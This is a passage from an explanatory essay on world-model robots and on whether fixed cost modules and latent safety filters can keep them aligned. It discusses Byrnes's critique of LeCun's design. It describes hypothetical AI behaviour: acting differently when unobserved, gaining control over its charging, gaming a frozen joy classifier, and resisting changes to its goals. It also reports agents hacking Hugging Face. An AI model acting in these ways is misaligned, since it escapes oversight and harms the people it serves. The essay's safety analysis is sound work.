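Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest checking for such gaps by writing many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark, and holding some back from training. If the system also meets the unseen requirements, it has probably learned more than the wording of the ones it saw. The check can require a lot of data. Their simplest method measures the average shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the difference in shortfall between old and new requirements to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, it uses 3,506 freshly drawn requirements with ten examples each. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of requirement that people thought to include.

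CoinRun's agents did not plan with a world model, but the critic result also applies to planners. If a planner had used that critic as its objective, a perfect world model would only have made it reach the wall more reliably. The two failures can also occur together, when a learned reward misgeneralizes and a planner then over-optimizes it. This can happen even if engineers set the cost function by hand, because a critic may still have to learn to predict the cost.

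### Success in imagination, failure on the robot

Some systems use the world model to train a policy instead of searching for a plan at each step. The policy acts, the model generates video of what happens next, and a reward network classifies whether the task succeeded. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a planner uses predictions to choose its current action, whereas training a policy on generated video passes prediction errors on to the policy. The policy can then repeat those errors long after training ends.

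Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, observed this while training a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They built their world model from a video generator with about five billion parameters and used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, in place of reality. During training, the policy's success in the world model's imagined videos could keep rising while its success in the simulator lagged behind, a gap the paper plots but does not quantify. In some imagined videos, the gripper picked up an object that it had actually missed.

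In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give numbers, though for a fixed policy. They moved a bowl to new positions, some inside the range covered by the world model's training data and some outside it, and ran the same policy 25 times per condition in the simulator and in each model.

| Task and bowl position | Success in simulator | Original model's estimate | Improved model's estimate |
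|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, unfamiliar | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, unfamiliar | 68% | 88% | 76% |

The policy had not been trained to exploit the model, so the 36-point gap in the second row existed before any optimization. Reinforcement learning would have rewarded successes that occurred only in the model like any others.

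To improve the model, Liu and colleagues had it predict the results of recorded actions and trained a critic, which used V-JEPA 2's representations, to tell the predicted sequences from the real ones. They then trained the model to reduce the difference. They tested each policy in 200 trials across four real-robot tasks. The starting policy succeeded in 31% of trials, the policy trained in the original model in 39%, and the policy trained in the improved model in 51%.

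World models predict false successes most often when a policy is weak. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted with simulated outcomes for four policies on three two-armed tasks. The baseline world model tended to show failed grasps as successful, especially when the true success rate was low. Its estimates of success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model.

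In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues studied how a model treats failures. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They ran the altered actions in a simulator to see which failed, then had the released model Cosmos Policy estimate their value. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the model scored 79% of 484 verified failures as likely successes. The average across four groups was 50%. The model was barely better than chance at ranking a success above a failure.

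Errors in the consequences a model predicts also make physical robots less successful. When Zhou, Li and colleagues trained policies inside the original Prophet, the robot succeeded in 46.0% of trials across four scenes, compared with 76.5% for policies trained in the repaired version. *GreenWAM* (2026) finds a related pattern in a policy that predicts video alongside its own actions. In randomized scenes, the policy succeeded in 85% of the episodes where its predictions were most accurate and 27% of those where they were least accurate. Part of that difference may arise because some scenes are harder both to predict and to act in.

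Training in imagination can still be useful. Even the original model in the *GroundedDream* experiment improved the robot's performance by 8 points. Jiang and colleagues gave each method 2,500 simulator recordings per task group and started from a policy that succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly on those recordings reached 44.6%, while their method, which used the recordings to build and update a world model, reached 69.5%.

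Exploitation doesn't always get worse with training. Liu and colleagues replayed imagined action sequences in the simulator at three points during training. Even in the original model, agreement between imagined rewards and true outcomes rose from 63% to 80% (F1 score, where 100% is perfect). Perhaps the policy's movements became more like the successful ones the model had seen.

### What the remedies cost

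A common remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. If five models make independent errors, the average has an error $\sqrt5$ times smaller, and the overestimate for the best of 1,000 equal plans falls from 3.2 to 1.4. This takes roughly five times the computation, and models trained on the same video tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate falls only to 2.5, and adding more models can't bring it below 2.3.

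An ensemble can also supply a warning. Where its members disagree, the planner can subtract a penalty:

$$\text{score}=\text{average}-\beta\times\text{disagreement}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how cautious the planner is. A high value steers it away from false successes, but also from good plans that are unfamiliar. If all the models predict the same successful grasp, there is no disagreement to penalize, even if the prediction is wrong.

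Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried a different uncertainty penalty. They trained a network to estimate how unreliable a piece of imagined video is, by comparing generated clips with recordings of what the same actions really produced. The policy then receives the reward

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)R$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $H$ is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. A success with $H=0.5$ keeps 85% of its reward if $\alpha=0.3$, but only half if $\alpha=1$.

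Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method without model updates. One group did slightly worse, at 61.6% against 64.0%, although a separate comparison of penalty strengths in the same paper gives 66.2% for that group. The best penalty strength varied between groups. Chen and colleagues explain that a penalty that is too strong throws away useful experience, while one that is too weak lets unreliable video mislead the policy. The reliability estimate is also a learned score, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit the estimate's mistakes too.

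A model that rejects almost everything can also seem accurate. In one group of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the released model wrongly approved only 2.5% of failures, but it also rejected 99.7% of successes, so its scores were useless for choosing between plans.

Staying near the training data avoids the regions where both networks are least reliable. A planner can do this by limiting its search to actions like those in the recordings, and reinforcement learning can do it by penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point. Chen and colleagues use such a penalty, while Liu and colleagues set theirs to zero. A system kept near its data cannot find a much better way of doing something than the recorded ways. If the recordings show people carrying one plate at a time, a strong penalty discourages the system from stacking plates.

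Shorter imagined sequences also help, because errors have less time to build up. Jiang and colleagues started some imagined attempts just before the point where the policy usually failed, instead of at the beginning of the task. Someone has to choose that starting point for each task. Without these later starts, average success on two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

The most direct remedy is to collect more real-world data. Timing matters because, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 2,500 recordings in each condition. When all of them came from the original policy, the final success rate was 77.5%. When the last 1,000 came from the partly trained policy, it was 82.5%. Adding 1,000 recordings from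 the original policy to the first 1,500 had raised the success rate by only 1.7 points, so the source of the new data mattered more than the amount. On a physical robot, though, each new batch of recordings takes operator time and includes failures with real objects.

The kind of failure in the new data also matters. Xu and colleagues found that a model learned to separate success from failure much better from altered versions of successful demonstrations than from the same number of ordinary failures. The average gap between the values it gave to successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the ordinary failures. Presumably this is because the altered versions show how a different action from the same starting point changes the result.

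In the task group with the 79% error rate, this retraining cut the share of failures that the model approved to 30%, but raised the share of real successes that it rejected from 31% to 38%. In another simulated kitchen, retraining on grasping examples alone reduced the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, though longer training recovered most of the loss.

New recordings mainly correct prediction errors. They show whether the bowl reached the plate, and in LIBERO a fixed rule uses that to decide whether the task succeeded. When the objective stands for what people want, a recording doesn't show whether the bowl should have been moved at all, so a person still has to judge that.

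## Can what people want be built into a fixed cost module?

Engineers could also put their judgement about the bowl into the machine before it moves anything. They would specify once which outcomes are bad, in a module that training never changes, while the rest of the system learns. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper without experiments, proposes a design of this kind. LeCun writes that almost all of its ideas come from earlier authors and that he offers a way to fit them together.

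### What the module computes

The cost module turns a state of the world into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. It has a fixed part and a trained part:

$$C(s)=\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,IC_i(s)}_{\text{intrinsic cost}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{l}v_j\,TC_j(s)}_{\text{critic}}$$

Here $s$ is the representation of either the current state or one that the world model predicts. Each $IC_i$ is a fixed function that represents one built-in drive, and each $TC_j$ is a trainable network. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ come from a separate module, the configurator, which sets up the whole system for the current task.

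Planning works much as it does in V-JEPA 2-AC, except that the planner minimizes the total cost of the states the world model predicts, $C(s_1)+\dots+C(s_T)$, instead of the distance to a goal image. LeCun also assumes that every module is differentiable, so software can compute how a small change in each action would change the total. The planner can therefore repeatedly adjust the actions to lower the total, instead of sampling hundreds of candidate action sequences.

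The critic is there because a plan covers only a limited stretch of time. It learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them, by reducing

$$\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\|^2$$

where $\delta$ is the delay between the state and the later cost. If a robot's battery usually runs flat an hour after it passes the charger without stopping, the critic learns to give passing the charger a high cost. The configurator can also use critic terms to express a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw. LeCun puts objectives inferred from watching experts in the critic too. So a particular person's wishes would mostly enter through the trained part, while the fixed part would hold what matters in every task.

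For practised skills, LeCun adds a faster mode in which a policy network goes straight from state to action. The network is trained to imitate the planner's results and uses neither the world model nor the cost module when it acts, so the fixed cost influences its actions only indirectly, through those results. If the network outputs a bad action in an unfamiliar scene, the cost module does not evaluate that action before the system takes it.

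### The drives on LeCun's list

| Drive | What the module would have to detect |
|---|---|
| Hunger | Low energy reserves, excessive power use |
| Pain and fear | Force overloads; dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity |
| Standing and walking (legged robots) | Posture |
| Curiosity and agency | New situations; actions with an observable effect |
| Company and praise | People nearby and how they respond to the robot |
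| Empathy | Joy or pain in people nearby |

LeCun also suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools.

A gauge can measure a robot's battery level, and an engineer can compute something like curiosity from the world model's prediction errors. Detecting joy would require training a network to recognize it and then freezing that network, so even a "non-trainable" module would contain something learned. LeCun mentions the social drives only briefly and does not describe how a robot would detect what they refer to.

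He is firmer about why the intrinsic cost must not change. He writes that neither learning nor outside modification should alter it, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could adjust the cost function, the easiest way to lower the cost would be to score every state at zero. V-JEPA 2's training had to prevent a similar shortcut in the encoder.

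However, the configurator can change the weights on locked functions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a guest is still drinking from a mug. Taking the mug has a cost of 8 on a fixed term for human displeasure, and leaving it has a cost of 5 on a critic term for an untidy table. With both weights at 1, the robot leaves the mug. If the configurator halves the weight on displeasure, the cost of taking the mug falls to 4 and the robot takes it, even though the displeasure function hasn't changed.

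LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including the safety guardrails, hard to control. He therefore suggests only simple reweighting for the fixed part and keeps more flexible changes for the critic. But simple reweighting was enough to lose the mug in the earlier example. Setting a minimum weight for each safety term would help, but engineers would have to decide how large each minimum should be compared with every task. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

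### Why hunger and curiosity favour control

The most detailed critique is Steven Byrnes's *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that the architecture might lead to a kind and controllable machine. But he argues that nobody yet knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to get that result, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably produce the opposite.

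Byrnes starts with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach if a system stays switched on, holds resources and keeps others from changing the goal. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". If a robot's world model predicts that people may not recharge it, plans that secure its power supply score better than plans that leave charging to people. The robot might sweet-talk its owners, or go somewhere it can recharge without permission. Costs for pain and boredom likewise favour control over people who might damage the robot or give it nothing new to do.

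Suppose a flat battery costs 100 and there is a 5% chance that nobody will recharge the robot even if it asks. Waiting for someone to do it then has an expected cost of 5. Going through a closed door to reach the charger costs 2 in effort, so the planner sends the robot through the door. If a social term adds 4 for annoying the household, going through the door costs 6 and the robot waits. But at night, when nobody notices, the social term adds nothing, and the planner sends the robot through the door again. The outcome depends on how well the social term captures what people object to, as opposed to what they visibly react to.

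The argument also depends on a capable planner. V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one movement ahead and could not represent a household's charging habits, let alone exploit them. But LeCun wants machines that plan at many timescales, which would make these options possible. Byrnes identifies the direction of the incentive but doesn't estimate its size, which would depend on the weights and on what else the robot could do. A battery cost that stays at zero until the charge falls below 10% would create a weaker incentive than one that always rewards more charge.

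Byrnes considers deleting hunger, pain and curiosity. He doubts this would work, partly because a system may need curiosity to learn at all, and partly because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. He also considers the argument that people have these drives and are still good colleagues, so engineers need only treat their machines well. He answers that most people also have innate drives toward kindness, friendship and following norms. Sociopaths feel hunger too, he notes, and treating them kindly does not make them kind. A machine with both sorts of drive would still face conflicts between them, as people do, and LeCun's proposal gives no strong reason to expect the social drives to win.

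### A score for joy

Because LeCun left out the details, Byrnes supplies his own version of the social drives and invites correction. In it, engineers record early video of the robot's behavior and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. They then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings and freeze it inside the cost module. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips, so delirious that they keep thanking it. The table shows the scores he suggests for that scene alongside invented scores for an ordinary family dinner.

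| Question | People on drips | Family dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | 10 | 7 |
| Are people nearby feeling joy? | 10 | 6 |
| Is the robot in people's company? | 10 | 9 |
| Is someone praising it? | 10 | 2 |
| Is someone in pain? (counts against) | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 40 | 23 |

The drips get the best possible mark on every question, so no set of weights can make the dinner win, whether an engineer or the configurator chooses them. Adding a question about consent would help, but consent depends on what happened earlier, and a single frame may not show it.

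Byrnes allows that the machine might not go looking for heroin, since he isn't trying to get any himself, even though it would presumably feel good. But this comparison makes LeCun's design look safer than it is, because the intrinsic cost also scores states that the world model only predicts. A plan that leads to the drips gets a low cost as soon as the planner predicts that outcome, even if the machine has never experienced the real thing. The planner would then choose that plan unless a short planning horizon, a poor prediction or some other cost term prevented it.

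Engineers could label pictures of the drips as bad and retrain the module before freezing it. That would fix the example Byrnes thought of, but the module would still be wrong about scenes that nobody thought to label.

### Generalization can fail twice

Byrnes's technical objection is that a learned network has to cope with unfamiliar situations at two points. The frozen classifier learned from labelled video and must score scenes unlike any in that video. The critic learned from past intrinsic costs and must score plans unlike any the machine has tried. If $W$ is what a plan would really cost by people's own standards and $I$ is the intrinsic cost it would really bring, the critic's total error splits in two:

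$$TC-W=\underbrace{(TC-I)}_{\text{critic}}+\underbrace{(I-W)}_{\text{classifier}}$$

These two errors correspond roughly to failures of what AI safety researchers call inner and outer alignment. In CoinRun, the critic learned to assign high value to the wrong thing even though the reward was correct, so the first error can occur without the second.

A planner's search makes both errors worse. In Byrnes's example for the classifier, a machine finds that films of happy people lower its cost and starts making its own. While changing the settings in its editing software, it hits on strange textures that lower the cost further because they happen to fool the frozen network. His example for the critic is a system that can invent new technology, so some of the plans open to it would change the world in ways no past experience covers. If the critic wrongly gives one of those plans a very low cost,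 the search is likely to find it.

LeCun's use of gradients supports the film example. Researchers often build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, by calculating which change to the input would move the network's output fastest. LeCun's planner does the same kind of calculation through the cost module and the world model, but it changes the actions rather than the input. It can reach only the states that actions produce, which are a narrower set than all possible images, though a robot that can turn a screen toward its own camera can still reach many images.

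Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans but expects the obvious versions to severely impair a machine's ability to learn and invent. He is more interested in interpreting the trained critic directly. If people could understand it well enough, they could compare it with their intentions and would not need a perfect intrinsic cost. A commenter on his post adds that the network that proposes actions might also fail by learning to minimize something other than the critic's score.

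Experiments have shown both kinds of error in small systems, such as CoinRun's critic and the vision-language judge that approved an unfinished nut assembly. These systems were simpler than a planning robot with a frozen classifier for joy, so Byrnes's prediction of "weird" motivations in such a robot is an extrapolation. The evidence does undermine any confidence that LeCun's list of drives would work as intended once coded.

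### Can a fixed cost read representations that keep changing?

Another reader of Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost takes representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the classifier's task easier, but thought it would make labelling harder. If someone is physically comfortable but psychologically distressed, the right label for a representation depends on which of the two it encodes, and people can't easily tell that from a list of numbers. He also said he was confused about how a fixed module could read representations that change as the system learns.

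His question exposes a real gap. Suppose the seventh number in a representation tracks whether a person is smiling and the twelfth tracks how bright the lamp is. Further training swaps them, in the encoder and the predictor alike. The prediction error stays exactly the same, because a sum of differences does not depend on their order. In symbols, for any reordering $\Pi$,

$$\|\Pi\hat s-\Pi s\|_1=\|\hat s-s\|_1\qquad\text{but in general}\qquad IC(\Pi s)\neq IC(s)$$

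Suppose further training swaps the internal features a model uses to represent smiles and bright lamps. A frozen cost that rewarded smiles would then reward bright lamps. Real training would change the features gradually, but nothing in the prediction loss keeps their meanings fixed.

Engineers could also freeze the encoder, as Meta's team did before training V-JEPA 2-AC. The cost module could then read its input reliably, but the encoder could never learn to represent anything it had missed, and LeCun wants a system that keeps learning. Alternatively, the cost module could have its own frozen encoder connected directly to the camera. It would read real frames correctly while the camera worked, but it couldn't read imagined ones, because a JEPA predicts representations, not images.

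The critic could fill that gap by learning to predict the frozen classifier's later output from whatever representation the system currently uses. This is probably the most workable arrangement, but it leaves all of the planning to the critic, which is the part that has to generalize to plans the machine has never tried.

Another difficulty is that the configurator in LeCun's design also tunes perception to extract what is relevant to the current task. The expression on a guest's face may not count as relevant to clearing a table. If perception drops that information, an empathy term can't take it into account, however well engineers wrote the term.

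### Proposals to change the design

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the critique, answered Byrnes's question by treating immutability as a matter of degree. In his view, a fixed module can still learn, but very slowly, through new versions that engineers release "with governance and caution". The upper levels of the world model should then also change slowly, so that the critic, the safety checks and people's own understanding can keep up. Leventov suggests that these levels might have to stay much the same over any five-year period. This would limit the drift, but it would also give up much of the continual learning that made the architecture attractive.

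Leventov also suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. He did not know how to train them alongside the critic but expected engineers to find a way. Such translations might also help with labelling, provided people could check their accuracy. He developed his ideas in two longer posts in May 2023. In the first, he argued that a modified version of LeCun's architecture might be technically possible to align. In the second, he proposed training the agent on the outputs of a language model that serves as an "exemplary actor", so that much of the objective comes from the language model instead of a hand-written list of drives.

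Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, proposed training a network on all the available video that shows realistic body language, then having it rate how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes objected that a network trained to predict the next frame can only predict frames. A third participant suggested training a simple classifier on the video model's internal features, using a modest number of clips labelled with people's feelings. Byrnes did not object to this, since training on unlabelled data first is already standard practice and nearly always works better than starting from scratch.

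This is the most plausible way for a model trained on video to contribute to an empathy drive. The model learns features from video that distinguish a grimace from a grin, and people provide the judgement that grins are good. Better features should reduce mistakes about who is happy, but they don't help with the heroin example, where people really do look happy and the engineers chose the wrong thing to reward. McCluskey did not think his method was sufficient for safety. He wrote that if he had to make the module immutable after deployment, he would "pray for a highly multipolar scenario", meaning a world in which no single system has most of the power.

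Byrnes concedes that human brains sometimes produce kindness, so a brain-like machine probably could too. But he adds that kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which engineers could hardly reproduce. He anticipates the objection that it is unfair to single out this module when every module in LeCun's paper is only a sketch. He replies that the order of the work matters, because if engineers finish the world model and the planner first, they will know how to build a capable machine before they know how to make it care about people. By 2025, Meta's researchers had built and tested an encoder, an action-conditioned predictor and a planner, but the planner's objective was still the distance to a photograph.

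Byrnes has continued to work on the module. In December 2025 he called for a field of "reward function design", and in July 2026 he published notes on aligning AI through human-like social drives. He has never rejected built-in drives, but he objects that the human versions work through some brain mechanism that nobody has yet explained well enough to code. He also likes that architectures such as LeCun's keep the world model and the critic in separate, labelled places, because an engineer then knows which one to inspect, even though each may be unreadable. A commenter doubted that the labels would stay accurate, since a critic needs some model of the world and values can end up in the world model.

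### A fixed controller instead of a fixed cost

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, published a design that keeps a different part fixed. System A learns by observation and System B learns by acting. System M, the controller, switches them between learning and acting and sends them data. A and B change throughout the machine's life, while M follows a hard-wired table of rules for when to explore, plan and act. M resembles the configurator more than the cost module because it mainly directs data and does not score outcomes, though it can also supply internal rewards.

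System M responds to signals such as prediction error and battery level, and also to simple built-in detectors for cues such as a direct gaze or a looming object. According to the paper, these detectors can be very crude. The preference for faces, for example, comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. This is an argument for hard-wiring social drives. If evolution could start human social learning with a trigger that simple, engineers might not need a complete definition of joy. But a T-shaped smudge also satisfies the trigger. That does little harm when the trigger only directs an infant's attention, but a planner might minimize a cost based on it by drawing smudges.

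Engineers would not write the rules of System M by hand. An outer search, modelled on evolution, would adjust a set of starting parameters $\phi$, build an agent from them, let it live a simulated life and score the result:

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(\text{life of the agent built from }\phi)$$

People would write only the fitness function $\mathcal{L}$ and the simulated environments, so their preferences would have to enter through those. The search would select whatever built-in drives worked in those environments, so a drive could match the fitness function in every simulation but diverge from it in a real home. The search would also take an enormous amount of computation, because it needs millions of data points and a whole life yields only one. The paper estimates that broad autonomous learning is probably decades away.

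Dupoux, LeCun and colleagues warn of this mismatch, which they call "alignment hacking". Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but proxies such as play and exploration drive them from day to day. When these proxies no longer fit the environment, animals can become addicted or harm themselves. Dupoux and colleagues say that artificial agents with similar proxy signals may have similar weaknesses. Byrnes makes a similar argument about heroin.

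To keep such systems under control, the paper mainly suggests auditing System M and keeping the ability to intervene in it or constrain it. In 2022, LeCun had ruled out modifying the intrinsic cost from outside. The first version of the hard-wired part seems likely to contain mistakes, so letting people change it is an improvement. But this also brings back instrumental convergence, since a planner can often achieve its present goal better if nobody changes that goal. The paper also raises the possibility that people owe these machines moral consideration if their bodily signals work like pain or fear.

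### From drives to guardrails

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture he gave at Brown University on 1 April, divides the objective into a task objective and guardrail objectives. The task cost applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrail costs apply to states along the way. If the terms simply add up, the planner minimizes

$$\text{Task}(s_T)+\sum_{t}\text{Guardrail}(s_t)$$

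A guardrail on the intermediate states could penalize carrying a full cup over an open laptop, which a goal image alone could not. A user can also change the task without touching the guardrails. Since the task comes from outside, the machine may have less need for permanent drives such as hunger and curiosity, which would remove part of Byrnes's complaint. The rest still applies, because almost any task gives some advantage to plans that keep the machine in control, and a guardrail against distressing people needs the same kind of classifier as an empathy drive. The slides contain no formula for such a classifier.

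LeCun's safety argument in the lecture was mostly about prediction. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called acting without being able to predict the consequences "a very bad way to produce an action" and said it might be dangerous. He is right, because a guardrail has nothing to check without a prediction, but accurate predictions alone would not have saved the mug on the kitchen table.

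LeCun is now trying to turn these ideas into products at his start-up, AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by the time of the lecture. The slides list being "controllable and safe" among the company's aims and mention uses in manufacturing, aerospace and healthcare. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports a similar emphasis on industry when LeCun visited Seoul in October. Fixed costs suit machinery fairly well. One of LeCun's examples is a jet engine with more than a thousand sensors, and an engineer can write down a temperature limit for one of those sensors to check. His favourite example of what AI still cannot do is clearing the dinner table, where the limits include not taking a plate from someone who is still eating.

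By October 2026, LeCun was dismissing the wider worry altogether. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called such incidents "totally preventable," said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

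LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, since a secure one would have stopped the hack whatever the agents' objective was. But a household robot can't work in a sandbox, because it has to work among people in their home. And if the agents did what people had asked and the result was still a break-in, the request must have left out something people cared about, which the intrinsic cost was supposed to supply. The incident is little evidence for or against LeCun's own architecture, because he regards today's language-model agents as a different kind of system that acts without planning.

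In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun again described the incidents as safeguard failures that better architecture and safety engineering can fix, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as calling an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

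Gradual progress would help, because engineers could find a bad cost term in a weak machine before they built a strong one. It would help less if the flaw stayed hidden until the machine could plan far enough ahead to exploit it, as with the charger behind the door. The comparison with jets is also limited. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear and then bend a real wing until it breaks. To test an empathy term the same way, someone would first have to specify what it must get right in homes and situations that nobody has filmed.

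## Can safety limits be enforced inside a learned world model?

Anyone can tell from a picture whether sweets have spilled all over a table, but pictures can't show everything an empathy term must get right. Robotics researchers have used labelled pictures of visible outcomes like spills to build guardrails that run on real robots. Most of these guardrails limit what the robot may do instead of adding a penalty to the planner's objective.

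### Penalties and limits

Suppose a robot can carry a drink across a room in two ways. Plan A takes 10 seconds and has a 5% chance of a spill. Plan B takes 20 seconds and has a 0.1% chance. A weighted penalty converts a spill into an equivalent number of seconds, $w$, and the planner picks the lower total:

$$\text{A: } 10+0.05\,w\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 20+0.001\,w$$

The planner chooses plan B only if $0.049\,w$ is more than 10, so a spill has to count as more than about 204 seconds. An engineer who thinks of a spill as two minutes of mopping would set $w$ to 120, and the robot would take plan A. A hard constraint instead discards every plan with more than a 1% chance of a spill, and the planner takes the fastest plan left. Of these two plans, only B meets that limit, so the robot would take it even if it lasted an hour.

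A limit has its own drawbacks. It treats a 0.9% risk the same as a 0.1% risk, so a plan that takes 19 seconds with a 0.9% risk would beat plan B. If every plan is over the limit, the robot needs a fallback that someone chose beforehand. A limit also depends on the risk estimate, so plan A passes if the world model puts its risk at 0.5%. In his lecture slides, LeCun calls guardrails constraints but draws them as costs, so it is unclear which he means.

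### From labelled pictures to a filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a limit that works on a world model's representations. They call it a latent safety filter. It sits between the robot's motors and whatever is steering the robot, which can be a trained policy or a person with a controller, and it replaces actions that would lead to failure. In their main test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They built the filter in these steps:

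1. They recorded 1,300 sequences, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were clean lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled sweets. They trained a DINO-WM world model on all of them.
2. They labelled by hand the images that showed a failure.
3. They trained a small classifier $\ell$ on these labels. It gives a representation $z$ a positive number if the scene is safe and a negative number if it is a failure.
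4. They used reachability analysis to find the states from which the robot can no longer avoid a failure, whatever it does.

Reachability analysis computes a value $V$ for every state:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(z,a)$ is the world model's prediction after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest safety score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose the arm has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so $\ell$ is, say, +1. But every available action leads to a spill, and the best of them has a value of −0.5. $V$ is then −0.5, before a single Skittle has hit the table. In a simulated test with blocks, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while $V$ turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

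The formula takes the minimum over time rather than the sum used for an ordinary reward, so safe moments cannot make up for a spill.

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for representations this large, so the team used reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions to train a network that approximates it, along with a safety policy that picks the action with the highest $V$. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted $V$ is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be 0, but the team set it to 0.3 for the Skittles, which leaves room for error.

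### Fewer failures, but not none

In simulation, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a policy trained with a penalty for toppling, and with an older kind of filter that blocks any action whose estimated risk of failure is above a set limit. Each method had 50 attempts.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
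|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Even with a tuned penalty, the policy learned to lift the green block when that meant knocking over a red one. The stricter risk filter mostly stopped the robot from doing anything. The latent filter did best, although it had only four fewer failures than the looser risk filter (10 against 14).

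For the Skittles, the team deliberately trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills lost a single Skittle. A policy trained on careful lifts dropped one Skittle in 15 lifts with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

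A filter that relies on a world model's predictions can fail in situations missing from the model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a forbidden zone. When the model was used to predict the car driving in, it showed the car jumping to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter using that prediction would approve the manoeuvre.

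Their remedy is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train an ensemble of extra predictors, measure how much its members disagree ($u$), and replace the classifier's score with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most disagreement the filter accepts and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. An uncertainty penalty would only make an unfamiliar plan less attractive, whereas this rules it out. The team tested it on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The robot failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the original, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. On a real robot playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had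 brought the tower down, and the new filter again prevented more collapses than the original.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that corrects unsafe actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the safety policy, as earlier filters did. This doubled the rate of completed tasks. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to walking humanoid robots.

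### The labels and the threshold

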